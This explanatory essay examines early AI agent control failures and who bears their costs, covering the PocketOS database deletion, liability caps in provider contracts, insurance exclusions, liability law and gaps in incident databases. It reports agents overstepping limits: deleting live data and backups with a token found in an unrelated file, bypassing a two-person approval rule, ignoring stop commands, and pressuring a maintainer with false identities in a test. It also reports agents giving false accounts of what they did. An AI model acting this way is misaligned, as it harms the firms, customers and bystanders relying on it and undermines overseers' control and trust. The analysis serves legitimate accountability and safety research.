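# Who bears the costs of early AI control failures, and whether that hides warnings

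## What an early control failure is, and why it matters who suffers it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending mail or spending money. Companies and private users already give agents real work, and the agents sometimes delete files, buy things or take a service offline when nobody wanted them to. An early control failure is a failure of this kind that happens while the stakes are still mostly small. Researchers study such failures partly for the losses themselves and partly because a small failure may show how a more capable system, with wider access, could fail on a larger scale. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of incidents that users posted on X, gives the example of coding agents that get round the guardrails against deleting files. Today the user loses some files, but the paper raises the concern that the same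 behaviour could occur in a military system or in critical infrastructure.

The same failure can harm some victims far more than others. Suppose an agent wipes a live database. A large company with separate backups and engineers on call loses an afternoon. A four-person firm whose only backup was on the same system loses its customer records and may lose customers as a result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar case, in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Do such losses fall disproportionately on people with few resources, small firms and countries with weak oversight? And do failures among these groups go unrecorded, so that nobody else is warned?

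### What counts as a control failure

A control failure happens when a deployed or tested AI system acts against the instructions or intentions of those responsible for it, and no one directed it to do the harm. Those responsible are the provider, which builds and supplies the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. A private user who sets a coding agent to work counts as a deployer.

An AI agent's action is a control failure if it breaks an explicit instruction or goes against the user's intention. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. This was a clear control failure. Another user asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, to clean up a desktop, and lost a folder with some 15 years of family photographs. This was also a control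 failure because the user plainly had not meant the agent to delete the folder, though they had not forbidden it.

If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion when its maker's policy forbids this, that is a control failure even though the chatbot only talks, because the provider is among those responsible. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an allegation of this kind against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last case comes from the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-based collection maintained by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A fraudster in the United Kingdom used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. This falls outside the definition, however large the loss, because it is misuse, meaning that a person deliberately used an AI system to do harm.

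Attacks on agents are harder to classify. Someone who hides an instruction in an email so that a company's AI assistant leaks data has directed the harm, although neither the provider nor the deployer wanted it. The definition therefore excludes the leak, even where careless design made it easy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events. It counts 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which had real consequences for someone. Another 285 records are vulnerability disclosures or researchers' demonstrations, and only five of those had real consequences. These figures cover only what people chose to disclose, so they cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents fail, but they do show why "AI agent incidents" need sorting before anyone reasons from them.

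An incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. Incidents can result from misuse as well as from control failures. When a model ignores an instruction in a closed test and no one is affected, that is a control failure but not an incident.

### Error and disobedience

It is tempting to call the Replit deletion disobedience and the lost photographs a mistake. From the outside the two are often hard to tell apart. In February 2026 an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting the emails of a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval, and her repeated commands to stop did not halt it. This looks like defiance. The director's own explanation, which *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relays, was more mundane: the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost her instruction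 in the process. When it deleted the emails, the rule against doing so may simply have been missing from the text it was working from. (That would account for the first deletions. It is less obvious that it accounts for the ignored commands to stop.)

The agent's behaviour afterwards does not settle the matter either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damage or leak files, sorts reports by how the agent reacted. Where the reaction is known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of reports, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of events in 11%. An agent that carries on may be ignoring the damage or may not have noticed it.

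Specialists with much better evidence disagree as well. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through a cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found 19 actions, in 10 runs, that went beyond the intended scope. One agent created false identities and pressed a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, the agents found shortcuts to the goal their testers had set, in an environment the testers had deliberately left open. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, put more weight on the fact that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. Some of the prompts were misconfigured, which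 favours Mitchell's reading. But a bad prompt does not explain the runs in which agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

Whether the software misread the instruction or refused it makes no difference to the owner of the photographs, who loses the same folder either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn from the loss. If an instruction drops out of a summary, the software has a defect in how it handles memory, which an engineer can try to fix. A tendency to override instructions whenever they obstruct a goal could become more dangerous as models become more capable. The definition of a control failure leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely establish it. Wang and colleagues similarly sorted 695 incidents by observable evidence rather than inferred mental states.

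### Who the weaker parties are

The worry about unequal costs concerns three groups. Low-resource users have little money, technical skill, support or legal help to prevent a failure or recover from one. Small firms have few employees, and often nobody whose job is security, backups or contracts. Weakly governed regions are countries or areas where no authority has both the duty and the means to record AI harms and act on them.

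These groups overlap only partly. A self-employed bookkeeper with no technical help, in a country without such an authority, belongs to all of them. But a pensioner with no technical help may live under an active regulator, and a bank in a country with no AI oversight still has lawyers and backups. A firm's size is also a poor guide to how much attention its owner can draw to a failure. The Replit deletion came to light on X, where it drew wide attention and, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note, forced the company to update its agent.

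By this definition, weak governance is also common in rich countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents as such, with New York's taking effect in 2027. Those laws covered a narrow range of systems and harms. According to an entry in the OECD monitor, Australia announced an AI regulator with rapid mandatory reporting in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

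Members of any group can also suffer as bystanders, meaning people or organisations harmed by an AI system they did not choose to use. In 2025 Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues point out that the customers who lost the service had never interacted with the agent.

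### The public incident databases

Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from three collections. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Human editors then check it against the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which requires a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and harm or a credible near miss. The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news articles about AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. It is now an open repository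 to which the public can submit cases for editors to review. Its entries are based on more than 10,000 media, research and legal reports, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024).

The collections differ widely in size. AIAAIC held 2,249 records in June 2026. By mid-November the numbering on the AI Incident Database front page had reached 1828, while the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards together. Each also misses much of what the others hold. Wang and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title, 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, and found only six events in both. All three collections rely heavily on published accounts, so a loss that the victim never mentions in public is unlikely to enter any of them.

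### The worry in four premises

The claim that unequal costs hide warnings is really an argument with four premises:

1. Weaker groups suffer more harm than their share of use would predict.
2. Their failures enter a record that others can read less often.
3. The missing records hold information that exists nowhere else.
4. Somebody would have acted on that information.

Testing the premise about harm requires measuring exposure, which is how much a group uses or comes into contact with AI systems in ways that could lead to the harm. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. A group can have a high harm rate because agents fail more often when its members use them, or because each failure does it more harm, as with the four-person firm and its only backup. A long list of victims from one group doesn't prove either cause, since the group may use agents more.

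Recording adds a further unknown. The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that end up in a readable record, and, as Mengesha and colleagues stress, a raw count mixes it with the other two quantities. If one measures harm by the number of incidents,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate.

In a hypothetical example, large companies run a million agent tasks and have 20 harmful failures, 10 of which are recorded in a database. Small firms run 200,000 tasks and have 10 harmful failures, one of which is recorded. The true rate of harmful failures is 20 per million tasks for the large companies and 50 per million for the small firms. The database shows rates of 10 and 5 per million, so the small firms appear safer even though their risk is higher.

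Mengesha and colleagues describe several steps at which a record of harm can be lost. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on, and then a database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The researchers expect dramatic harm to well-resourced, English-speaking victims to be more likely to get recorded. One episode at the AI Incident Database fits that expectation. In 2026 its editor, Atherton, went back through local coverage in Kosovo and added earlier incidents that had received little or no attention from media abroad. These additions show that a database's contents depend on where its editors look, but they don't show how often agents fail in Kosovo, because most were faked political videos and images, which are cases of misuse.

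A failure can go unrecorded without a warning being lost. A warning signal is information from a small failure that should raise the expected chance or size of a larger one. Suppose an agent loses a shopkeeper's instruction when it summarises a long conversation, and the same product has already done this to a safety director at Meta. The shopkeeper's case would add to the count and might reveal a worse consequence, but the mechanism was already public. The premise about information holds only if some unrecorded failures differ in kind from the recorded ones, or occur only under conditions that better-recorded users never meet. Even then, the provider may have the evidence in its developer logs, the records of model activity that an AI company keeps and can search. If the information is unique and missing, its absence changes the outcome only if a provider, deployer or authority had the means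 and motive to respond.

Either premise can be true without the other. Costs can be unfair without hiding any warning. If small firms lose far more per failure, but the same failures also strike large companies that publish what went wrong, others can still learn from them. Warnings can also be hidden when nobody bears an unfair share of the costs. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that, without legislation and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge incidents publicly, because doing so increases their legal and reputational exposure. If a large bank restores its database in an afternoon and tells nobody, it bears its own modest cost, but nobody else can learn from the failure.

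## What it means to bear the cost: the first loss and who pays in the end

A bank that restores its own database bears the whole cost, but many losses spread to others. When an agent wipes a software company's booking records, the company's customers lose a day's trade, its staff work through the weekend, and months later insurance or a court ruling may shift some of the financial loss to someone else. Whether small firms and low-resource users "bear the costs" of control failures therefore depends on when one measures them and whether one counts dollars or hardship.

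### Four costs, and two ways to measure them

The first loss is what the failure itself destroys or spends, such as deleted files, an unwanted purchase or the hours a service is down. The recovery cost is the money and labour needed to restore things to how they were, including the time it takes to find someone able to help. It can far exceed the first loss. For example, an agent that silently alters forty records out of ten thousand has done little damage, but somebody may have to check all ten thousand. Passed-on losses are those that customers, suppliers and employees suffer because the victim cannot do its work. The final burden is the loss each party is left with after all refunds, contract claims, insurance payments and court judgments.

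Economists make a similar distinction about taxes. A shop hands the sales tax to the treasury, but its customers may pay most of it through higher prices. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately bears a tax. Similarly, an AI provider that compensated every victim of a failure would try to recover the money from its subscribers, so a rule that makes providers pay doesn't guarantee that weaker users escape the cost.

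Absolute loss is the amount lost, and relative loss is that amount compared with what the victim has. Suppose two firms each lose $50,000. The smaller firm has $500,000 in annual revenue and loses 10% of it, while the larger has $5 billion and loses 0.001%. If both keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the smaller firm loses its profit for the year, while the larger makes that much profit in less than an hour.

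The two measures can rank groups in opposite orders. If agents caused a hundred such losses at large firms and ten at small ones, the large firms would bear more than 90% of the dollars, yet each small firm would have lost ten thousand times as much relative to its revenue. So the premise that weaker groups suffer more than their share can be true of relative loss and false of absolute loss in the same data. Relative loss is the better guide to fairness, though comparing losses with revenue measures it only roughly. A well-funded start-up with almost no sales may absorb a $50,000 loss more easily than a grocer with large sales and thin margins.

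### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion in Wang and colleagues' catalogue of incidents happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. Most later coverage relies on it. Crane was angry, had already contacted lawyers and had an interest in who was blamed, so his account needs to be read alongside the replies.

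Four companies were involved in the event. PocketOS was the deployer. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, so Anysphere and Anthropic were both providers. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data. The rental firms, which had no say in PocketOS's choice of tools, were bystanders.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software that developers use for testing, when it encountered mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway's servers. Deleting it required an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion.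 The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database along with its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Reporters treated this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, which makes the explanation weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in *git*, a tool that tracks versions of code, but the deletion did not go through git. It was still a control failure, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

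The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS resumed operating from the three-month-old copy, with large gaps. Customers who had signed up after that copy was made no longer had accounts, but the payment system kept billing them.

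The 30-hour outage cited in many reports comes from Crane's post, where 30 hours is how long Railway had gone since the deletion without being able to tell him whether it could recover the data. The rental firms were probably without a working system for less time than that, but they were without their recent records for longer, until Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact.

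According to a Railway spokeswoman cited in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed a colleague was already working on the ticket. For most of two days, then, the obstacle was not technical. The case progressed when Crane reached Cooper on X, where Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days. (The post is not quite consistent about this contact. It quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.) An owner with no following would have had the same backups on Railway's servers but a weaker means of getting anyone to look for them. Better paid support can also shorten the wait. Chandler mentions a developer who lost a database to another coding agent and got it back within 24 hours after upgrading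 to a more responsive support plan at Amazon's cloud service.

Railway disputed parts of the story. Crane had written that every Railway token gave full access and that the backups had been deleted with the volume. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that the company kept separate disaster backups off site. He also conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the agent had used an old route into the system that lacked the 48-hour delay built into Railway's dashboard. Railway has since added that delay to the old route and to the deletion of backups. Cooper's statement to Leib placed more responsibility on the customer, describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement after the recovery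 from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies that supplied the agent, when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The first loss was temporary, since Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Crane and his customers did most of the recovery work, and Railway's staff did some. The passed-on losses fell on the rental firms and on the people waiting for cars. None of the published accounts gives a figure for any of this, or reports that Anysphere, Anthropic, Railway or an insurer paid anything, or that PocketOS compensated the rental firms. As far as outsiders can tell, those who first bore the losses were left with them. Crane describes the rental firms, too, as small businesses.

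Even the public records differ on the size of the loss. The AI Incident Database notes that Railway helped to recover the data. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but omits the recovery. Anyone relying on the OECD entry to add up losses would count the recovered data as permanently lost.

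### What the contracts leave with the customer

If Railway had kept no spare copy, PocketOS would have had to seek compensation under its contracts, and agent providers' standard terms offer very little. They include a disclaimer, under which the customer accepts the risk that the product fails, and a cap on what the provider owes if it is liable anyway.

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, a customer who lets Cursor's agents run code without manual review assumes all the risks of doing so, including data loss and system outages. The company excludes liability for indirect damages such as lost profits, and caps its total liability for everything else at $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. In *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, Schneider (2025) traced the clause making users bear all the risks of the tool's suggestions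 to a June 2025 change to the terms.

As another rough illustration, a firm with three developers who each pay $40 a month will have paid $720 in six months. If the firm loses $50,000 because of an agent, it can recover at most about 1.4% of the loss under such a cap, and only if it establishes that Anysphere was liable.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that buy access to its models, cap liability at twelve months of fees and exclude liability for lost data, revenue and profits. These limits protect both Anthropic and the customer. The same formula applies to every customer, so a business that spends $2 million a year on the models has a $2 million cap, but the cap is unrelated to how much the customer could lose. A small firm with a $20 subscription can give a model access to systems that its entire livelihood depends on.

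Private users can claim the least. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", which the software takes on the user's behalf, and say that these may not operate as the user intended. The terms cap Anthropic's liability at six months of payments or $100, whichever is greater, so somebody who pays $20 a month and loses 15 years of family photographs could claim at most $120. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic, or cover its losses and legal costs, for claims arising from their use of the service. Read literally, this clause would let Anthropic bill a pensioner if an agent working for the pensioner damaged a stranger's property and the stranger sued the company. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause that far, and the terms state that some jurisdictions do not allow such limits.

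Other companies have similar terms. Cognition, which also sells coding agents, makes the customer responsible for all uses of the service in its *Platform Terms of Service*. Railway's *Terms of Service* also cap damages, and they require the customer to defend Railway against certain third-party claims.

Providers do take on one kind of loss. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, and its liability cap does not apply to that promise. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for organisations, has a similar indemnity. Treating these claims differently from other losses is defensible, since the provider chose the training data and the customer cannot inspect it. Still, the indemnity is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is too unpredictable for any provider to accept liability for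 it. Large customers' lawyers worried about copyright early, and the providers found a way to cover that risk.

Larger customers can get better terms on failures too. In its agreement for organisations, Anysphere warrants that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes, a promise missing from its standard terms. Crane quotes that documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. An organisation with the warranty could try to argue that a wiped database breaches it, but the argument might fail because the same agreement repeats the clause on automatic execution. Railway's enterprise agreement requires each party to indemnify the other for third-party damages, while its standard terms mention only the customer's duty to defend Railway.

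In the PocketOS case, the rental firms had an agreement with PocketOS, which had agreements with Anysphere and Railway. PocketOS reached Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic. A rental firm that wanted compensation would naturally have turned to PocketOS, which could then have claimed a few hundred or a few thousand dollars from its own supplier. A small business in the middle of such a chain can owe its customers far more than it can collect from its suppliers, unless it has limited its own liability in the same way, as PocketOS may have done.

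Legislation limits these clauses to some degree. California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms for most of the world. The state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, but an accidental deletion is neither. Australia goes further and lets courts strike out unfair standard terms in contracts with businesses that have fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million, a kind of protection that many countries give only to consumers.

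Disputes may leave little public record. Anthropic requires its business customers to settle them by binding arbitration, in English, in San Francisco or Dublin, and without class actions. Railway also requires arbitration and a class-action waiver. Arbitration is usually private, and few small firms would travel to San Francisco over a $720 claim. Terms that leave the loss with the customer therefore also make it less likely that a public judgment will describe the failure.

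### Insurers step back

A firm that cannot recover from its provider may turn to its insurer, and the outcome depends heavily on which policy it holds. Commercial general liability insurance covers third-party claims for injury or property damage. It offers little help with a wiped database because the standard American wording, which the insurance data company Verisk drafts, has not counted electronic data as tangible property for about two decades. Professional liability insurance would be relevant if the rental firms sued PocketOS for failing to provide its service. Cyber insurance can cover the policyholder's own recovery costs and lost income, but some policies cover only security breaches, while others also cover accidental system failures. When an authorised agent uses a valid token to delete a volume, no intruder is involved, so the payout may depend on the policy's wording.

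Since 2025 some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several liability products, including professional liability. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk issued optional clauses, available from January 2026, that let general liability insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point. Insurers that receive permission may not use the exclusions, and these filings do not show how many small firms now hold a policy with such a clause.

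The exclusions also affect different parties. If PocketOS's customers sued, a clause like Berkley's would leave the company to pay them out of its own funds. Verisk's clauses matter more to bystanders who suffer physical harm, because the deployer loses its coverage and may have little money of its own. Neither type of exclusion is the reason a firm would go uncompensated for its own deleted data.

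In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a specialist policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. A large company has a broker who can find such a policy or negotiate away an exclusion, and it can absorb the loss if neither works. A four-person firm that renews a standard package every year may discover a new exclusion only when it makes a claim.

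### Liability law

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so the rental firms could sue Anysphere or Anthropic without being subject to either company's cap on liability. But courts in common-law countries are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost income that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. A rental firm whose supplier's database has vanished is in much the same position. Courts make exceptions where the parties have a special relationship, and a rental firm could try to show that it qualifies for one, though this would add to its legal costs.

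The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will help private victims. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the victim, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

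Small firms cannot claim under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and, for the first time, the destruction or corruption of data. The owner of the lost photographs would have a case if the agent was defective, but PocketOS, as a company, would not. A self-employed bookkeeper is a natural person but has only limited protection. The directive excludes property used *exclusively* for professional purposes, so it covers a laptop used for both home and work, but it excludes any data the victim uses for professional purposes. If an agent ruined the laptop and the client files on it, the bookkeeper could claim for the laptop but not the files. The directive also doesn't cover lost income on its own.

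A second European proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of that gap. It would have made fault easier to prove in national courts by giving claimants access to evidence and, under certain conditions, presuming that the defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. Businesses could have used it as well as individuals. In February 2025 the European Commission, which had proposed the directive, said it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw it, which it did later that year. Firms therefore rely on their contracts and on the ordinary fault rules of 27 member states.

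California took a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new right to sue and does not change liability caps. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The law covers deployers as well as providers, so if a rental firm had sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not have argued in its defence that the agent acted on its own initiative, which is what Crane's post says happened. PocketOS could still have argued that Railway and Anysphere were partly to blame.

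In a Canadian case, a tribunal rejected that kind of defence without any special statute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online body for small claims, rejected the argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

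Moffatt had a screenshot, a tribunal that was cheap to use, and a large corporate defendant that had put the chatbot on its own website. Even with these advantages, he waited about 15 months for a sum that many people would have written off. The decision binds no other court, and it concerned wrong information, which is a simpler matter than an agent's unwanted action. It moved the loss to Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, but not to the chatbot's supplier, which was not a party. C$812 is a negligible sum for Air Canada. On the same reasoning, a two-person travel agency with the same chatbot would owe its customers, and whether it could recover any of that money from the supplier would depend on their contract.

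### Whether the deployer should carry the loss

Anysphere and Anthropic, the latter in its consumer terms, both state that they would not offer their services without limits on liability. This is a commercial position, not evidence, but the economic argument for it is reasonable. A provider cannot see whether a customer is using a $20 subscription to work on a hobby project or on the only copy of a hospital's records. If it had to cover every loss in full, it would have to raise the price for everyone, and hobbyists would subsidise customers with more at stake. Since the largest absolute losses tend to occur at large firms, unlimited liability could easily make small customers worse off. The contracts give no figures for how much the caps actually lower prices.

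The other half of the reply is about prevention. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. For agent failures this will often be the deployer, which decides what the agent can reach and knows which data it must not lose. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, written after the PocketOS deletion, recommends staging keys that don't work on live systems and backups in a separate account or with a separate vendor. Neither costs much, and an independent nightly copy would have limited Crane's crisis to an afternoon.

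The reply holds for backups, even for a very small firm, but it is weaker for the other steps that led to the loss. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Customers could not see the old route without a delay, and Railway closed it for all of them with one change. Only Anysphere and Anthropic could have altered the agent's readiness to search unrelated files for a key and then use it. Calabresi's principle would divide this loss among several parties, but the standard contracts leave nearly all of it with one.

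A small firm also probably cannot do the checking that the reply expects of it. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose. A bank can run an agent through thousands of trial tasks before letting it near live data, but a four-person firm will try it for a week and almost certainly won't see a failure that occurs once in ten thousand tasks. Anysphere's standard terms even forbid customers to probe or scan the service, and allow them to share benchmark results only if they include everything needed to replicate the tests. Crane paid for what he regarded as the best model on the market and added his own safety rules. A firm in that position can accept the standard terms or do without the tool, and doing without it is a disadvantage if competitors are using it.

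Customers who cannot negotiate can still leave, which sometimes shifts the loss back to the vendor. Fortune reported that a wave of users cancelled after Cursor's support chatbot invented a policy, and the company bore the loss. The users had noticed the fault quickly and compared notes on public forums. Rare deletions are harder to punish this way, because each victim sees only one case and may blame bad luck or their own mistake.

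The rental firms could not have done any of these things. They could have kept printed copies of their bookings, as some businesses do, but they had no way of knowing that a coding agent could reach the storage that held their Saturday bookings. They did not choose the agent, could not have limited its access, and saved money from its use only if it lowered PocketOS's prices. The reasons for leaving a loss with the deployer do not explain why the deployer's customers should share it.

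## What counts of reported incidents can and cannot show

The weekend incident at PocketOS involved one company, so it cannot establish whether small firms in general suffer more than their share. That requires a comparison between groups, and counts from public incident databases are an ambiguous basis for one. If only 2% of a database's entries concern small firms, it could be because agents rarely harm such firms, because the firms rarely use agents, or because they seldom report losses.

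### From shares of harm to shares of records

A group suffers disproportionately if its share of all harm is larger than its share of all exposure. Let e stand for a group's exposure, h for its harm rate and r for its reporting rate, and let Σ mean adding up over all groups. For any group i:

share of exposure = eᵢ ÷ Σe

share of harm = eᵢhᵢ ÷ Σeh

share of records = eᵢhᵢrᵢ ÷ Σehr

A group's share of the harm divided by its share of exposure equals its harm rate divided by the average harm rate for all use. The group therefore suffers disproportionately exactly when its harm rate is above average, regardless of how much it uses AI agents. Similarly, its share of the records divided by its share of the harm equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate for all harmful failures. If the group reports less reliably than average, its share of the records will be smaller than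 its share of the harm.

The gap can be large. Suppose two groups give agents a million tasks in total. Group A gives 900,000 of them, has one harmful failure per thousand tasks, and has 20% of those failures recorded in a database. Group B gives the other 100,000, has two harmful failures per thousand, and has only 2% of them recorded. A then has 900 harmful failures and B has 200, so B has 10% of the use and 18% of the harmful failures. But the database holds 180 records from A and four from B, so only about 2% of the records come from B. Anyone who combined those records with accurate usage figures would conclude that B's rate of harmful failure was a fifth of A's, when it is actually double.

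An analyst who knows how much each group uses agents, but not how reliably it reports, can at least work out what different assumptions would imply. For the same 184 records:

| How many times likelier A's failures are to reach the database | B's harm rate compared with A's | B's share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal reporting) | one fifth | 2% |
| 5 | equal | 10% |
| 10 | double | 18% |
| 20 | four times | 31% |

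With these numbers, B is worse off than A if A's failures are more than five times as likely as B's to reach the database. The records are compatible with every row. Nobody appears to have measured the reporting ratio for large and small firms, or for rich and poor users of AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that usage figures for most kinds of AI harm do not exist or are not public.

Even a complete database would count an afternoon of lost work at a bank and the loss of a four-person firm's customer records as one incident each. To measure relative loss, somebody would have to record how much each victim lost and how much it had before.

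Many records also omit which group the victim belongs to, so they can't be used to compare groups. Mengesha and colleagues met this difficulty when they tried to track AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. (Such attacks are misuse rather than control failures, but the records have the same gap.) They used the telecoms company Verizon's yearly survey of data breaches, which draws on police, insurers and forensic firms and is far richer than any AI incident database. For the year to October 2024, it listed 927 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance, and the victim's size was unknown in 648 of them. A year later, the size was unknown in 892 out of 1,300. Breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50 while the sector's total rose by 40%. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in who supplies Verizon with data, and they declined to say whether the problem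 was getting better or worse.

### Six filters between a failure and a record

Mengesha and colleagues name six successive steps at which a record of harm can be lost: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and scope.

Detection means that somebody can notice the harm. An empty database is hard to miss, but a few altered records may go unnoticed for months. Even well-equipped companies miss incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recall that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's security researchers ran a test without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. Once this was known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Those companies had a reason to look again and staff who could do it, but a small firm may have neither.

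Attribution means that somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. A shopkeeper whose bookings vanish may blame the hosting company or a wrong click. Attribution is hardest for bystanders. Without Crane's post, few of the people who came for their rental cars after the PocketOS deletion would have connected the missing bookings with a coding agent. Recording the incident then requires evidence, which may not survive if the agent wiped the laptop it was running on.

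An incident passes the disclosure filter only if the evidence reaches someone who will report it. Confidentiality clauses, private arbitration and fear of embarrassment make this less likely, and they affect large companies at least as much as small ones.

Whether a database records an incident depends on who runs the database and what they read. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to come across in articles. Some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow foreign sources, but a loss reported only in a local paper will still be recorded only if one of a small number of volunteers finds it. The report must also fall within the database's scope. If the rules require a specific event, they will exclude harm done to many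 people a little at a time.

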